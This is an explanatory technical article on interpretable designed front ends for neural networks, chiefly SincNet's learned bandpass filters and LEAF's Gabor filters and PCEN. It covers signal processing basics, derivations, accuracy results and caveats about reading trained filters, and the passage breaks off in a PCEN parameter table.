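# Designed front ends for interpretable neural networks: learned bandpass filters and other constrained first layers

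## Filters, spectra and what can be read from a first layer

A designed front end is a first stage of a neural network that can perform only one kind of operation, which engineers already understand. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before, and training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training usually determines what the first layer computes, but in a designed front end a person chooses the kind of operation in advance. For instance, the layer may have to be a set of filters that each let through one band of frequencies, so that training sets only where the bands lie. A person can then read the result as a list of frequencies in hertz (cycles per second). The layers after the front end make up the back end, which in most such models is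 an ordinary network whose parameters cannot be read this way.

Researchers have built front ends of this kind for speech, environmental sound, brain recordings, machine vibration and images. Judging how informative their readable numbers are requires a little signal processing, most of it older than neural networks.

### Sampled signals and filters

A signal usually represents a physical quantity that changes over time. A microphone measures air pressure, an electrode on the scalp measures voltage, and a sensor on a gearbox measures acceleration. To store the signal, a converter records its value at regular intervals. The number of values recorded per second is the sampling rate, which is often 16,000 in speech research.

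A recording cannot accurately capture frequencies above half its sampling rate. The textbook section *The Sampling Theorem* gives examples that can be converted to a rate of 1,000 samples a second. At that rate, a 90 Hz wave gets about 11 samples per cycle and a 310 Hz wave about 3.2, and both can be recovered exactly. A 950 Hz wave cannot, because its samples are identical to those of an inverted 50 Hz wave. This effect, called aliasing, cannot be detected from the stored samples alone.

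A digital filter computes each output sample as a weighted sum of recent input samples:

y(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n−1) + … + h(L−1)·x(n−L+1)

Here x is the input, y is the output, and the L weights h are the filter's taps. The filter moves forward one sample and repeats the sum with the same taps. This operation is convolution, and the first layer of a convolutional network typically performs it with dozens of filters on the same signal (a filterbank). The simplest useful filter has two taps, both equal to one half, so each output is the average of two neighbouring samples. Slow waves pass through almost unchanged, while the fastest wave the recording can hold averages to zero because it flips sign at every sample.

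If a pure sine wave goes into a filter, a sine wave of the same frequency comes out, possibly stronger, weaker or later. The lecture notes for McGill University's *MUMT 618* describe this property as fundamental to linear systems. We can therefore describe a filter by its frequency response, which is how much it amplifies or weakens each frequency. A bandpass filter has a response near one inside a band and near zero outside it, and the edges of the band are its cutoff frequencies.

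A filter's taps define its passband in cycles per sample, so converting the band to hertz requires the sampling rate of the data that actually reached the filter. Taps that pass 300 to 600 Hz in a recording at 16,000 samples per second pass 150 to 300 Hz in one at 8,000.

An ordinary convolutional layer uses free filters, in which training sets every tap separately. In a parametric filter, a formula computes all the taps from a few learned numbers. The best-known example is SincNet, which has two learned numbers per filter, the lower and upper cutoff frequencies. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) applied it to speech in *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet*.

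### Two tones through one filter

Suppose a recording sampled at 16,000 Hz contains two equally strong tones, at 440 Hz and 2,000 Hz, and a filter is meant to pass 300 to 600 Hz. The filter has 251 taps, the length Ravanelli and Bengio used. Plotted in order, the taps form a ripple at about 450 Hz, the middle of the band. The ripple is strongest at the centre of the filter and fades towards both ends.

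The 251 taps span 15.7 milliseconds. When the 440 Hz tone lines up with the ripple, most of the products of tap and sample are positive and their sum is large. Half a cycle later, the sum is just as large but negative. The 2,000 Hz tone goes through 31 cycles in that time, and its products keep changing sign and cancel at any alignment. Since the filter only multiplies and adds, its output for the mixture is the sum of its outputs for the separate tones. This output contains the 440 Hz tone at almost full strength, delayed by about 8 milliseconds, and less than one percent of the 2,000 Hz tone.

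No real filter switches sharply between blocking and passing at its two cutoffs. A perfect bandpass filter would need infinitely many taps, as Ravanelli and Bengio point out, so any shorter filter is an approximation. They taper the taps with a Hamming window, a standard bell-shaped curve, to limit the distortion from cutting the filter short. With this kind of taper, the transition from blocked to passed frequencies is roughly as wide as four times the sampling rate divided by the number of taps, which is about 255 Hz for 251 taps and 1,255 Hz for 51 taps. When the cutoffs are 300 and 600 Hz, the 51-tap filter's transition is about four times as wide as the band itself. The table gives the strength of a tone after passing through each filter with these cutoffs, as a fraction of its strength before.

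| Tone | 251 taps | 51 taps |
|---|---|---|
| 440 Hz | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 700 Hz | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 Hz | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The short filter passes a 700 Hz tone, which is outside its band, more than half as strongly as a 440 Hz tone inside it, although the filters are nominally identical.

A single frequency band can be enough for a simple device to respond to speech. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe Radio Rex, a 1920s toy dog that moved when sound energy at 500 Hz released a spring. That frequency is roughly the lowest resonance of the mouth and throat in the vowel of "Rex", so the dog appeared to come when its owner called. Because the front end was one band and the back end was a spring, "it responds to 500 Hz" describes the toy almost completely. A neural network does far more processing after its first-layer filters, so their frequency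 bands describe less of what it does.

### The spectrogram and the mel filterbank

A spectrogram shows which frequencies are present in a recording at each moment, which is useful for speech and music because their sound changes over time. To make one, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, commonly 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each window has at each frequency. The result is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. A filterbank produces much the same grid, because the strength of each bandpass filter's output over time is, in effect, one row.

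Most audio models then merge the frequency rows into fewer, wider bands on the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception. A common formula converts a frequency f in hertz to 1127·ln(1 + f/700) mels. The step from 300 to 400 Hz is 107 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz is only 24, in line with the ear's poorer resolution at high frequencies. A mel filterbank spaces its bands evenly in mels, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The program adds up the energy in each band and takes the logarithm, since people also hear loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale.

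The log-mel spectrogram is itself a designed front end, with no trained parameters. In *Au-M-ol* (2026), which describes a medical speech model built on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, 80 mel bands and 30 seconds of sound give a grid of 80 by 3,000. Large models still use this representation. Among systems from October 2026, *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) uses 128 mel bands with the same windows, and the audio encoder in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also starts from log-mel spectrograms. A learned front end therefore has to compete with a fixed one that needs no training and that large developers still choose.

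The designers of the mel filterbank based it on experiments on human hearing, which don't guarantee that it suits every task. Ravanelli and Bengio argue that it smooths the spectrum and may blur narrow details, such as a speaker's pitch, that help to tell voices apart. Free filters on the raw waveform avoid this. *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* (2016) cites several speech-recognition studies in which the trained first layer resembled a set of narrow bandpass filters. However, among the free filters that Ravanelli and Bengio trained to identify speakers, some had a noisy frequency response and some passed several unrelated bands at once. One can plot such a response, but it has no short description. Parametric filters are a compromise, since they have a fixed shape and adjustable bands.

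### Why the first layer

The first layer's input is measured in physical units, such as sound pressure over time, so a filter's frequency response can be plotted in hertz. An acoustician, a neurologist or a maintenance engineer can compare that response with what they know about voices, brain rhythms or bearings. For images, frequency is measured in cycles per pixel across two dimensions.

The second layer mostly can't be read in terms of input frequencies. Between layers, a network applies a nonlinear step, often one that keeps positive values and shrinks or removes negative ones. Applied to a 440 Hz tone, this step adds 880 Hz, 1,760 Hz and other frequencies that were not in the input, so there is no longer a simple frequency response from input to output. The second layer also mixes the outputs of all the first-layer filters, so a single number there may depend on eighty bands in combination.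 An engineer could still force the second layer to be a bandpass filter, but it would filter the changes in those mixtures, and few people have any intuition for what a given band would mean.

Researchers who want to know what later layers do therefore have to experiment on them. *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017) describes one method, which adjusts a waveform step by step until it excites a chosen filter as strongly as possible and then plots that waveform's spectrum. In these plots, the spacing of frequencies across the layers resembled the mel scale. But each plot describes only one input that strongly excites the filter, and does not show how the filter responds to other inputs.

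The concepts a network computes with need not line up with its individual neurons, so a unit in a later layer may not stand for one thing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from this old point in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, but they found that neurons in language models gave as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into more readable pieces. This is encouraging for interpreting later layers. Somebody still has to find out what each neuron responds to, whereas a cutoff frequency has its meaning before training begins.

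### Readable by design or explained afterwards

*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) reviews 102 articles on models that predict or diagnose machine failures, and sorts the methods by when they introduce the explanation. Some researchers train whatever network works best and explain it afterwards, for example by fitting a simpler model that imitates it or by scoring how much each input contributed to an output. Others constrain the model from the start, so that its structure is simple enough to follow or its computations correspond to real-world quantities. Designed front ends belong to the second group.

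The main argument for explaining a network afterwards is that it doesn't require giving up performance. Many of these methods also work on any model, including one already in use. Cummins and colleagues found this approach slightly more common than the other, and suggest that one reason is the appeal of complex, high-performing networks. The weakness of explaining afterwards is that the explanation is separate from the model. A simple model that imitates the network can agree with it on most inputs but go wrong on unusual ones, which are often the ones people ask about.

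Readability by design removes that gap, because a person reads the same numbers the model computes with. If a filter's cutoffs are 300 and 600 Hz, it passes exactly that band, apart from the soft edges in the table above. However, the constraint may rule out something the network needed. A designed front end also makes the model only partly readable, because an opaque back end still makes the decision. A person can know every band exactly without knowing why the model classified a recording as a dog bark.

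### Four questions to ask of a front end

A filter's actual passband can differ from the one its parameters specify if the filter has too few taps, the sampling rate is wrong or the code has a bug. This is easy to check by computing the frequency response from the taps and comparing it with the cutoffs.

Even an accurate description of trained filters may reveal little about what training did, because the filters also depend on their initialisation, the values their parameters start from. Ravanelli and Bengio started their cutoffs at those of a mel filterbank, though they note that random values are possible too. If the trained bands resemble the mel scale, the resemblance may come from training or from the initialisation. To find out which, one has to compare the filters before and after training, or train again from a different initialisation and see whether the bands end up the same.

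The learned filters alone do not show whether the later layers use the bands as a reading of the filters suggests. SincNet does not learn a separate gain, or volume, for each filter, and Ravanelli and Bengio leave it to the later layers to give a filter more or less importance. To interpret their trained filterbank, they added up the frequency responses of all the filters and looked for peaks. This sum counts a filter equally whether or not the later layers use its output. Stronger evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a model to measure what that part contributes. Here, one would silence a band and see which decisions change.

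Restricting the first layer to bandpass filters may reduce accuracy and limit the range of tasks it suits. A sharp click, for example, spreads its energy over all frequencies at once, so a bandpass filter matches it poorly, and a free filter might learn a better shape. With little data, though, having fewer numbers to learn can help. In Ravanelli and Bengio's tests of speech and speaker recognition, SincNet made fewer errors than both free filters and mel features. But speech, with its pitch and resonances, is close to the ideal case for filters that pick out bands. Later work compared accuracy across many kinds of sound, including work on LEAF, a front end of smooth-edged bandpass filters known as Gabor filters.

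## SincNet: two cutoff frequencies per filter

Before SincNet, several groups had trained free filters on raw speech. Palaz, Collobert and Magimai.-Doss (2013), in *Estimating Phoneme Class Conditional Probabilities from Raw Speech Signal using Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a network that recognised phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, directly from the waveform. They plotted the frequency responses of five randomly chosen first-layer filters and found that each responded to different bands. Palaz, Magimai.-Doss and Collobert (2015), in *Analysis of CNN-based Speech Recognition System using Raw Speech as Input*, got their best results with filters only 50 taps long, which covered about 3 milliseconds of speech. They attributed ripples in the frequency responses to the filters' short length.

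*Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs* (Sainath, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) used far more data, over 2,000 hours of speech, and its waveform network matched one that used log-mel features. *Training neural network acoustic models on (multichannel) waveforms* (Weiss, 2015) showed the learned filters. With 40 filters, most were bandpass, and they were narrower at low frequencies than at high ones, as in a mel filterbank. With more filters, they were "not all bandpass anymore". Some covered wide bands, and others were harmonic stacks, which pass a low frequency and its multiples.

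Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, add that the noisy and multi-band shapes of free filters appear especially when training data is scarce. Ordinary training adjusts every tap only to reduce errors on the training examples, so a filter can keep stray frequencies that do no harm or happen to help on a small dataset. One of their experiments used 12 to 15 seconds of training speech from each of 2,484 speakers, or 8 to 10 hours in total. The filters trained on 2,000 hours were mostly clean, so the noise may largely result from too little data.

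A filter with several bands can still be useful. When someone speaks with a pitch of 120 Hz, the sound also contains 240 Hz, 360 Hz and higher multiples, and a harmonic stack, which has a band at each of these frequencies, picks them all up at once. SincNet gives up such filters so that every filter in its first layer has exactly one band.

### From a band to a list of taps

An ideal low-pass filter passes everything below its cutoff and nothing above it. To get a bandpass filter, take a low-pass filter with cutoff f2 and subtract one with a lower cutoff f1. The frequencies that both pass cancel out, which leaves the band from f1 to f2:

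G(f) = rect(f / 2f2) − rect(f / 2f1)

The function rect equals one between −1/2 and 1/2 and zero elsewhere. The factors of two appear because the spectrum includes negative frequencies, so a low-pass filter with cutoff f2 covers the range from −f2 to f2, which has width 2·f2.

The inverse Fourier transform converts this frequency response into taps by adding up one wave for every frequency the filter passes. For a low-pass filter with cutoff f, this means integrating a cosine from −f to f, and the result is sin(2πfn) / (πn). If sinc(x) stands for sin(x)/x, we can write the same thing as 2f·sinc(2πfn). The taps of the bandpass filter are then

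g[n] = 2·f2·sinc(2π·f2·n) − 2·f1·sinc(2π·f1·n)

Here n counts samples from the middle of the filter, and the cutoffs f1 and f2 are in cycles per sample, which is the frequency in hertz divided by the sampling rate. For a band of 300 to 600 Hz at 16,000 samples per second, f1 is 0.01875 and f2 is 0.0375. At n = 0 both sincs equal one, so the middle tap is 2·(f2 − f1), or 0.0375.

Many textbooks and programs, including DSPRelated's *Window Method FIR Filter*, define sinc(x) as sin(πx)/(πx) instead. If a programmer uses that version in the formula above without removing the extra π, every cutoff will be about 3.14 times too high. The network will still train, but its learned cutoff values won't match the bands its filters actually pass.

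Loweimi, Bell and Renals (2019), in *On Learning Interpretable CNNs with Parametric Modulated Kernel-based Filters*, rearranged the formula in a way that makes the shape of the filter easier to see. In the notation used here, with B for the bandwidth f2 − f1 and fc for the centre of the band, it becomes

g[n] = 2B·sinc(πBn)·cos(2π·fc·n)

The cosine is a wave at the centre frequency, and the sinc is a hump that makes the wave fade on both sides. A narrower band has a longer hump. The hump first reaches zero 53 samples from the middle of the filter for the 300 Hz band above, and 320 samples from the middle for a 50 Hz band.

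SincNet's filters extend only 125 samples to each side of the middle tap, and the Hamming window weights the middle tap by 1 and the outermost taps by 0.08. Ravanelli and Bengio tried other common windows and saw no significant difference in performance.

The formula allows training to make f1 negative or push f2 below f1. To prevent this, SincNet uses the absolute value of f1 as the lower cutoff and adds the absolute value of f2 − f1 to get the upper one. In a GitHub copy of the published code, the layer in *dnn_models.py* stores a lower cutoff and a bandwidth, and adds 50 Hz to each before building the filter. It also caps the upper cutoff at half the sampling rate. With 80 filters, the lowest one starts with a stored cutoff of 30 Hz and a stored bandwidth of about 23 Hz, but it is designed to pass 80 to 153 Hz, so the stored values alone give the wrong band. SpeechBrain, a widely used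 speech toolkit, has the same 50 Hz defaults in its version of the layer.

A layer of 80 free filters with 100 taps each has 8,000 parameters, while the SincNet version has 160. Doubling the filter length raises the free layer's count to 16,000 but leaves SincNet's unchanged, so longer, more selective filters need no extra parameters in SincNet. With the 251 taps that Ravanelli and Bengio used, the free layer would have 20,080. The difference hardly affects the size of the whole model, because the back end includes three layers of 2,048 units with more than eight million parameters in total. The constraint matters because it keeps the filters from learning shapes that aren't bandpass.

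### How training moves a cutoff

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the error E changes as that parameter changes. For a free filter, the gradient is a list with one entry per tap, which we can call d[n]. SincNet computes the same list and then works out how a change in the cutoff would change all the taps together. The derivative of g[n] with respect to f2 is simply 2·cos(2π·f2·n). With w[n] for the Hamming window, the gradient for the upper cutoff is

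∂E/∂f2 = Σ d[n]·w[n]·2·cos(2π·f2·n)

The gradient for the lower cutoff has f1 in place of f2 and a minus sign in front.

Raising the upper cutoff slightly lets the filter pass an extra thin slice of frequencies at f2, and the sum in this formula measures whether that slice would increase or reduce the error. If it would reduce the error, the cutoff moves up. With 251 taps, the slice is about 250 Hz wide rather than infinitely thin, but frequencies further away have almost no effect on the update.

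Training searches only locally for a SincNet filter's cutoffs. If a filter around 500 Hz would be more useful at 3,000 Hz, its gradient contains almost no information about that. The filter can reach 3,000 Hz only if the steps along the way also reduce the error, so the result may depend on the starting cutoffs. A filter with freely learned taps is less restricted because it can start to pass 3,000 Hz while still passing 500 Hz.

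### Accuracy on speakers and speech

Ravanelli and Bengio first tested the design on telling speakers apart, in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018). The network received sound in 200-millisecond chunks. It passed each chunk through the 80 sinc filters, two ordinary convolutional layers and the three large layers mentioned above, then output a probability for each speaker. To classify a whole sentence, they averaged these probabilities over all its chunks. They mainly compared this network with the same network using free filters. They also trained networks on mel filterbank features and on MFCCs, which are older, more compressed features derived from the mel filterbank.

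The first dataset was TIMIT, a collection of short sentences read by American English speakers. For each of 462 speakers, five sentences were used for training and three for testing. SincNet assigned 33.0% of chunks to the wrong speaker, compared with 37.7% for free filters, and its error fell faster during training. Each chunk contained only a fifth of a second of speech, and averaging over a sentence reduced both error rates to around 1%. The second dataset was LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, with the 2,484 speakers and 12 to 15 seconds of training speech described earlier.

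They also tested speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They used the output of the last hidden layer as a numerical summary of a voice and measured how similar two summaries were. The impostors were people the network had not trained on. The usual score is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the real speaker.

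For speech recognition, Ravanelli and Bengio used TIMIT again, along with DIRHA, a dataset of speech with background noise and room echo. The TIMIT score is the phone error rate, the percentage of speech sounds that the system gets wrong, and the DIRHA score is the same measure for words. All the numbers in this table are percentages, and lower is better.

| First layer or features | TIMIT, speaker | LibriSpeech, speaker | LibriSpeech, verification | TIMIT, phones | DIRHA, words |
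|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 0.99 | 2.02 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Mel filterbank | 0.86 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 18.3 | 40.1 |
| Free filters | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 18.1 | 40.1 |
| SincNet | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 17.2 | 37.2 |

SincNet has the lowest error in every column, but some of the margins are tiny. Of the 1,386 sentences in the TIMIT speaker test, SincNet and the mel filterbank each got about 12 wrong, and the free filters got about 23 wrong. On LibriSpeech, the free filters came close to SincNet, while the mel filterbank did much worse. The amount of data may explain the difference. The TIMIT training set has roughly two hours of speech, which is probably too little to learn the free filters' 20,080 taps well. LibriSpeech has four or five times as much. If so, SincNet's advantage over free filters should shrink further as datasets grow.

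The speech recognition results are more reliable. Ravanelli and Bengio trained each model five times from different random starting values, and the standard deviation across runs was between 0.15 and 0.2 points. SincNet beat free filters by 0.9 points on TIMIT and 2.9 on DIRHA, well beyond this variation.

Only part of that advantage comes from learning the cutoffs. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner (2022), in *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition*, trained SincNet on TIMIT phones both with the cutoffs frozen at their starting values and with the cutoffs learned. Learning them lowered the phone error rate from 18.0% to 17.5% with 30 filters, and from 18.3% to 17.6% with 40. Even with frozen cutoffs, the network was about as good as Ravanelli and Bengio's networks with mel features or free filters.

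### Peaks near pitch and formants

Ravanelli and Bengio trained SincNet on LibriSpeech speakers and summed its filter responses to get what they call the cumulative frequency response. It had three peaks. The first was near voice pitch, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women. The second was at about 500 Hz, the average first formant of English vowels (formants are the resonances of the mouth and throat). The third ran from 900 to 1,400 Hz, a range that includes some second formants, such as that of the vowel /a/ at about 1,100 Hz. The free filters also responded more strongly to low frequencies but had no clear peaks at the formants. Ravanelli and Bengio concluded that SincNet had adapted its filters to speaker identification.

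The interpretation is plausible, because pitch and formants differ between speakers. But the researchers matched the peaks to speech sounds after seeing the plot. The second formants of English vowels range from below 1,000 Hz to above 2,000 Hz, so a peak almost anywhere in that range would have fitted some vowel.

Of the three peaks, the pitch peak is the weakest evidence that training changed the filters. With the starting values in *dnn_models.py*, the cumulative response of 80 untrained filters already has its maximum between about 150 and 200 Hz, because the mel scale concentrates filters at low frequencies and none of them starts below 80 Hz. The other two peaks are better evidence because they are not in the starting filterbank.

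The length of the filters also limits what we can infer from a peak near the pitch. A common design formula for the Hamming window, slightly tighter than the rough rule used earlier, gives a transition from passed to blocked frequencies that is 3.3 × 16,000 / 251, or about 210 Hz, wide. That is twice the difference between the average male and female pitch.

The narrowest band the code allows is 50 Hz. The sinc hump for such a band is much longer than the filter, so the Hamming window largely determines the shape of the taps, and the actual response is wider than 50 Hz. For a band centred on 135 Hz, the response falls to half strength about 60 Hz from the centre on each side, so the filter is about 120 Hz wide. It passes a 234 Hz tone at 12% of full strength, which is enough to roughly separate a typical man's pitch from a typical woman's. However, it passes a 115 Hz tone at 93%, so it barely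 distinguishes two men whose pitches differ by 20 Hz, the kind of difference a system for identifying speakers would need.

The network could still measure pitch accurately. The output of a low-frequency filter rises and falls with the voice, and the back end could work out the pitch from the time between peaks over 200 milliseconds. It could also use the higher multiples of the pitch. In either case, the measurement would happen after the front end, so nobody could read it from the cutoffs.

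### Coverage and use

The cumulative response shows that the filters cover a band but not that the network uses it, because SincNet leaves each filter's gain to the later layers. In *dnn_models.py*, the code first takes absolute values of the filter outputs and keeps only the largest of every few neighbouring ones. A normalisation layer then multiplies each filter's output by learned factors, and the second convolutional layer applies its own weights. Training could make these factors and weights nearly zero for a filter in the middle of a prominent peak without changing the plot.

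The way the code scales the filters can also distort the plot. The code divides each filter's taps by twice the filter's bandwidth, so the middle tap always equals one. As a result, a filter 300 Hz wide amplifies the sound inside its band about four times as much as a filter 1,200 Hz wide. If the plot adds up frequency responses computed directly from these taps, the narrow filters dominate the total, and mel spacing puts most of them at low frequencies.

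Palaz and colleagues had already used a more informative sum in 2015. For each vowel, they fed the middle of every example into their network and recorded which first-layer filter responded most strongly. They then added up the frequency responses of the five most active filters, weighting each by how often it came first. For the vowel in "see", the most active filter had a weight of 0.28 and the fifth 0.08. The resulting curves resembled the smooth outline of a vowel's spectrum. This method at least connects the filters to particular sounds, although a filter can be strongly active without later layers using its output.

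Even the bandwidths need careful interpretation. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner found that some SincNet filters stayed narrow and formed a regular filterbank, while others grew much wider and overlapped them. Starting with 128 filters, they discarded the wide ones that covered the same frequencies as narrow ones, which left only 39. Descriptions in terms of pitch and formants leave out the wide filters, which affect accuracy. Adding fixed wide filters to 30 fixed narrow ones reduced the phone error rate from 18.0% to 17.7%.

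In principle a network shouldn't need wide filters, since it could add up the outputs of several narrow ones. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner suspected that the steps immediately after the filters made this difficult, because keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values discards the precise timing of each wave. When they removed this step after the first layer and reduced the data later instead, the error fell from 17.5% to 16.8%, although some wide filters still appeared. Their explanation is not proven, but it suggests that a learned bandwidth may reflect a weakness of the back end rather than a property of speech.

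### A band of added noise

Ravanelli and Bengio also tested whether the networks would learn to suppress a known band of noise, as a sensible front end should. They added strong noise to the TIMIT recordings between 2,000 and 2,500 Hz, trained SincNet and the free-filter network to recognise speech, and plotted the filters' cumulative frequency responses during training. After one hour of speech, only SincNet's response had a valley in the noisy band, but both networks' responses had a visible one by the end of training.

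This is better evidence than the peaks near the formants, because the experimenters chose where to put the noise and the filters moved away from it. The noise band is 500 Hz wide, more than twice the 210 Hz transition, so the filters can easily resolve it. On a mel scale, five or six of the 80 filters would start inside this band, so the initialisation could not have caused the hole.

A hole in the cumulative response is also easier to interpret than a peak, because the back end may ignore a band that a filter passes, but it has almost no access to a band that no filter passes, whatever its weights are. SincNet normalises each chunk of sound before filtering it, so strong noise at 2,200 Hz can still make all the other frequencies quieter. Apart from this small effect, the hole shows that the network has largely stopped using the noisy band.

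The experiment is less favourable to the sinc constraint than it might seem, because the free filters also developed the hole, and it was visible in the same kind of plot. For a question as broad as whether the network avoids a certain band, free filters were just as readable after training. SincNet developed the hole sooner, which is consistent with its having so few parameters. Outside the noisy band, the two responses looked rather different, with SincNet making more use of the range from 500 to 2,000 Hz. Since the task and recordings were the same, at least some of what one reads from a trained filterbank depends on the type of filter. Ravanelli and Bengio presented the experiment as a demonstration and did not report how much the plots changed between runs.

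### Triangles, gammatones and Gaussians

The rectangular band is convenient but hard to achieve with a short filter. Loweimi and colleagues kept the cosine at the centre frequency and replaced the sinc function with other shapes, each still described by a few learned numbers.

Squaring the sinc turns the rectangle in the frequency response into a triangle, the shape of the bands in a standard mel filterbank. It also makes the taps fade faster, in proportion to 1/n² rather than 1/n, so less is lost when the filter is cut to a fixed number of taps. A Gaussian fades faster still and gives a bell-shaped band. It makes the filter a kind of Gabor filter, as in LEAF. The third alternative was the gammatone, a standard model of the filters in the inner ear, which rises quickly and then dies away. Besides its bandwidth, it has an order parameter that controls the shape of the rise.

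They trained all of these on TIMIT phones with 200 milliseconds of input and the same five-layer back end. For comparison, they trained a similar network on conventional filterbank features.

| First layer or features | Shape of the band | Phone error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filterbank features | fixed | 18.5 |
| Free filters | unconstrained | 18.2 |
| SincNet | rectangle | 17.6 |
| Squared sinc | triangle | 16.9 |
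| Gaussian | bell curve | 17.0 |
| Gammatone | ear model | 17.2 |

All four constrained designs beat free filters, which supports Ravanelli and Bengio's result through work by a different research group using a different back end. The ranking among the four is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper Loweimi and colleagues report an error of 17.4% for SincNet with the same input length. That differs from the figure in the table by 0.2 points, which is as large as some of the gaps between designs. They suggest that the differences between designs are small because the five later layers can compensate for an imperfect band shape.

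The length of the input affected the error far more than the type of filter did. When the network received 25 milliseconds at a time, the usual window for a spectrogram, the error was 27.7% with SincNet and 30.0% with free filters. At 200 milliseconds, the errors were 17.4% and 18.2%. The longer input therefore cut the error by more than ten points, while SincNet's filters cut it by about two points with short inputs and less than one with long inputs.

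Loweimi and colleagues then compared the learned filters with what researchers know about hearing. The trained networks had many more filters below 2,000 Hz than above, which is consistent with the mel scale and similar scales. The learned order of the gammatone filters averaged 4.39, close to the value of four that engineers use to model the ear. However, individual orders ranged from 1.73 to 6.80, and the paper does not give the starting value for training. If it was four, an average near four would not mean much.

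The Q factor of the learned filters (centre frequency divided by bandwidth) tended to rise with frequency, as it does for mel filters. This trend appeared in three runs from different initialisations. Q varied a lot between individual filters, whereas it changes smoothly across a hand-designed filterbank.

The filters' finite length also limits how narrow their bands can be. Loweimi and colleagues give SincNet's filter length as 129 taps, about half of what Ravanelli and Bengio report. A 129-tap filter with a Hamming window is at least 225 Hz wide at half strength, so at 3,000 Hz its Q factor cannot exceed about 13. The learned cutoffs can specify a much narrower band, such as 100 Hz at 3,000 Hz, but the filter would not reach the Q factor of 30 that this implies.

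Finally, Loweimi and colleagues compared SincNet's average frequency response with the statistics of speech. From about 1.4 million short frames of TIMIT training data, they computed the average level at each frequency, how much the level varied, and its entropy, a measure of its unpredictability. All three were highest in roughly the same low-frequency region where SincNet's response peaked. They concluded that the network gives the most weight to the part of the spectrum that carries the most information.

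Ravanelli and Bengio compared the curves by eye, and agreement between curves that all peak at low frequencies is weak evidence, especially since a mel filterbank would show much the same pattern without any training. The average response also measures how much the filters cover each frequency, not how much the network uses it. The noise-band experiment suggests that filters don't move to a band just because it contains a lot of energy. When Ravanelli and Bengio added strong noise between 2,000 and 2,500 Hz, the filters moved out of that band because the noise didn't help in recognising speech.

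## LEAF: accuracy across many kinds of sound

Ravanelli and Bengio tested SincNet only on speech, which suits bandpass filters unusually well. In *LEAF* (2021), Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues at Google argued that any replacement for the mel filterbank should be shown to work on many kinds of sound. They also questioned the mel filterbank itself, because researchers have revised the mel scale several times and later attempts to repeat the listening experiments behind it failed.

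LEAF (short for "learnable audio frontend") follows the same steps as a log-mel spectrogram, but training adjusts each step. LEAF learns the filters, how to average their output over time, and how to reduce the difference between loud and quiet sounds.

### Gabor filters, energy and pooling

LEAF's filters are Gabor filters, and each has two learned numbers, a centre frequency η and a width σ. The taps are

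φ(t) = e^(−t²/2σ²) / (√(2π)·σ) · e^(i2πηt)

Here t is the number of samples from the middle of the filter, and η is the centre frequency in cycles per sample. The first part is a bell curve, with σ setting its width, and the second is a wave at frequency η. The taps are complex numbers, so in practice each filter is a pair of real-valued filters, one a cosine multiplied by the bell curve and the other a sine multiplied by the same curve.

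Maciejko (2026) points out in *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet* that Gabor filters, unlike SincNet's, need no window. Their bell-curve envelope fades to almost nothing, so cutting it short does little harm. A Gabor filter's frequency response is also a bell curve, centred on η, and no other shape is as compact in time and frequency together.

This works only while the bell curve fits inside the filter. LEAF's filters have 401 taps, or 25 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. For a band about 90 Hz wide at half strength, the outermost taps are 1% as large as the middle one. Narrower bands need longer curves, and LEAF allows σ to reach 944 samples. At that limit, the outermost taps are 98% as large as the middle one, so the filter would end as abruptly as a sinc without a window.

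The width of the band at half strength is 0.375 times the sampling rate divided by σ. Zeghidour and colleagues describe the bandwidth as 1/σ in the same units as the centre frequency, but with the formula above, 1/σ is in radians per sample. Treating it as cycles per sample gives a bandwidth 2π times too large.

LEAF then computes the squared modulus by squaring the outputs of the cosine and sine filters and adding them. When a 440 Hz tone passes through the pair, both outputs swing between positive and negative, but one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle, so the sum of their squares is constant. This sum measures the energy in the band at each moment and hardly changes if the recording shifts by a fraction of a cycle.

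LEAF then applies Gaussian low-pass pooling, which smooths this energy with another bell curve and keeps one value for every 160 samples, or 100 per second. LEAF learns a separate curve width for each band, since a wide curve gives a steadier measurement and a narrow one preserves quick changes. Instead of smoothing, SincNet keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. With 40 filters, LEAF's output has the same size as a 40-band mel spectrogram, so it can replace one in any network.

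### Per-channel energy normalisation

LEAF's last stage, which replaces the logarithm, comes from *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting* by Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), who wanted phones to recognise "Ok Google" from across a room. They objected that the logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero energy, uses much of its range on near-silence, and gives different values for the same word at different volumes.

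Their alternative, per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), divides the energy in each band by a running average of its recent past. If E(t) is the energy in one band at time step t, the running average M and the output are

M(t) = (1 − s)·M(t−1) + s·E(t)

PCEN(t) = (E(t) / (ε + M(t))^α + δ)^r − δ^r

| Symbol | What it controls | Value in Wang and colleagues' fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| s | how quickly the running average follows the sound | 0.025 |
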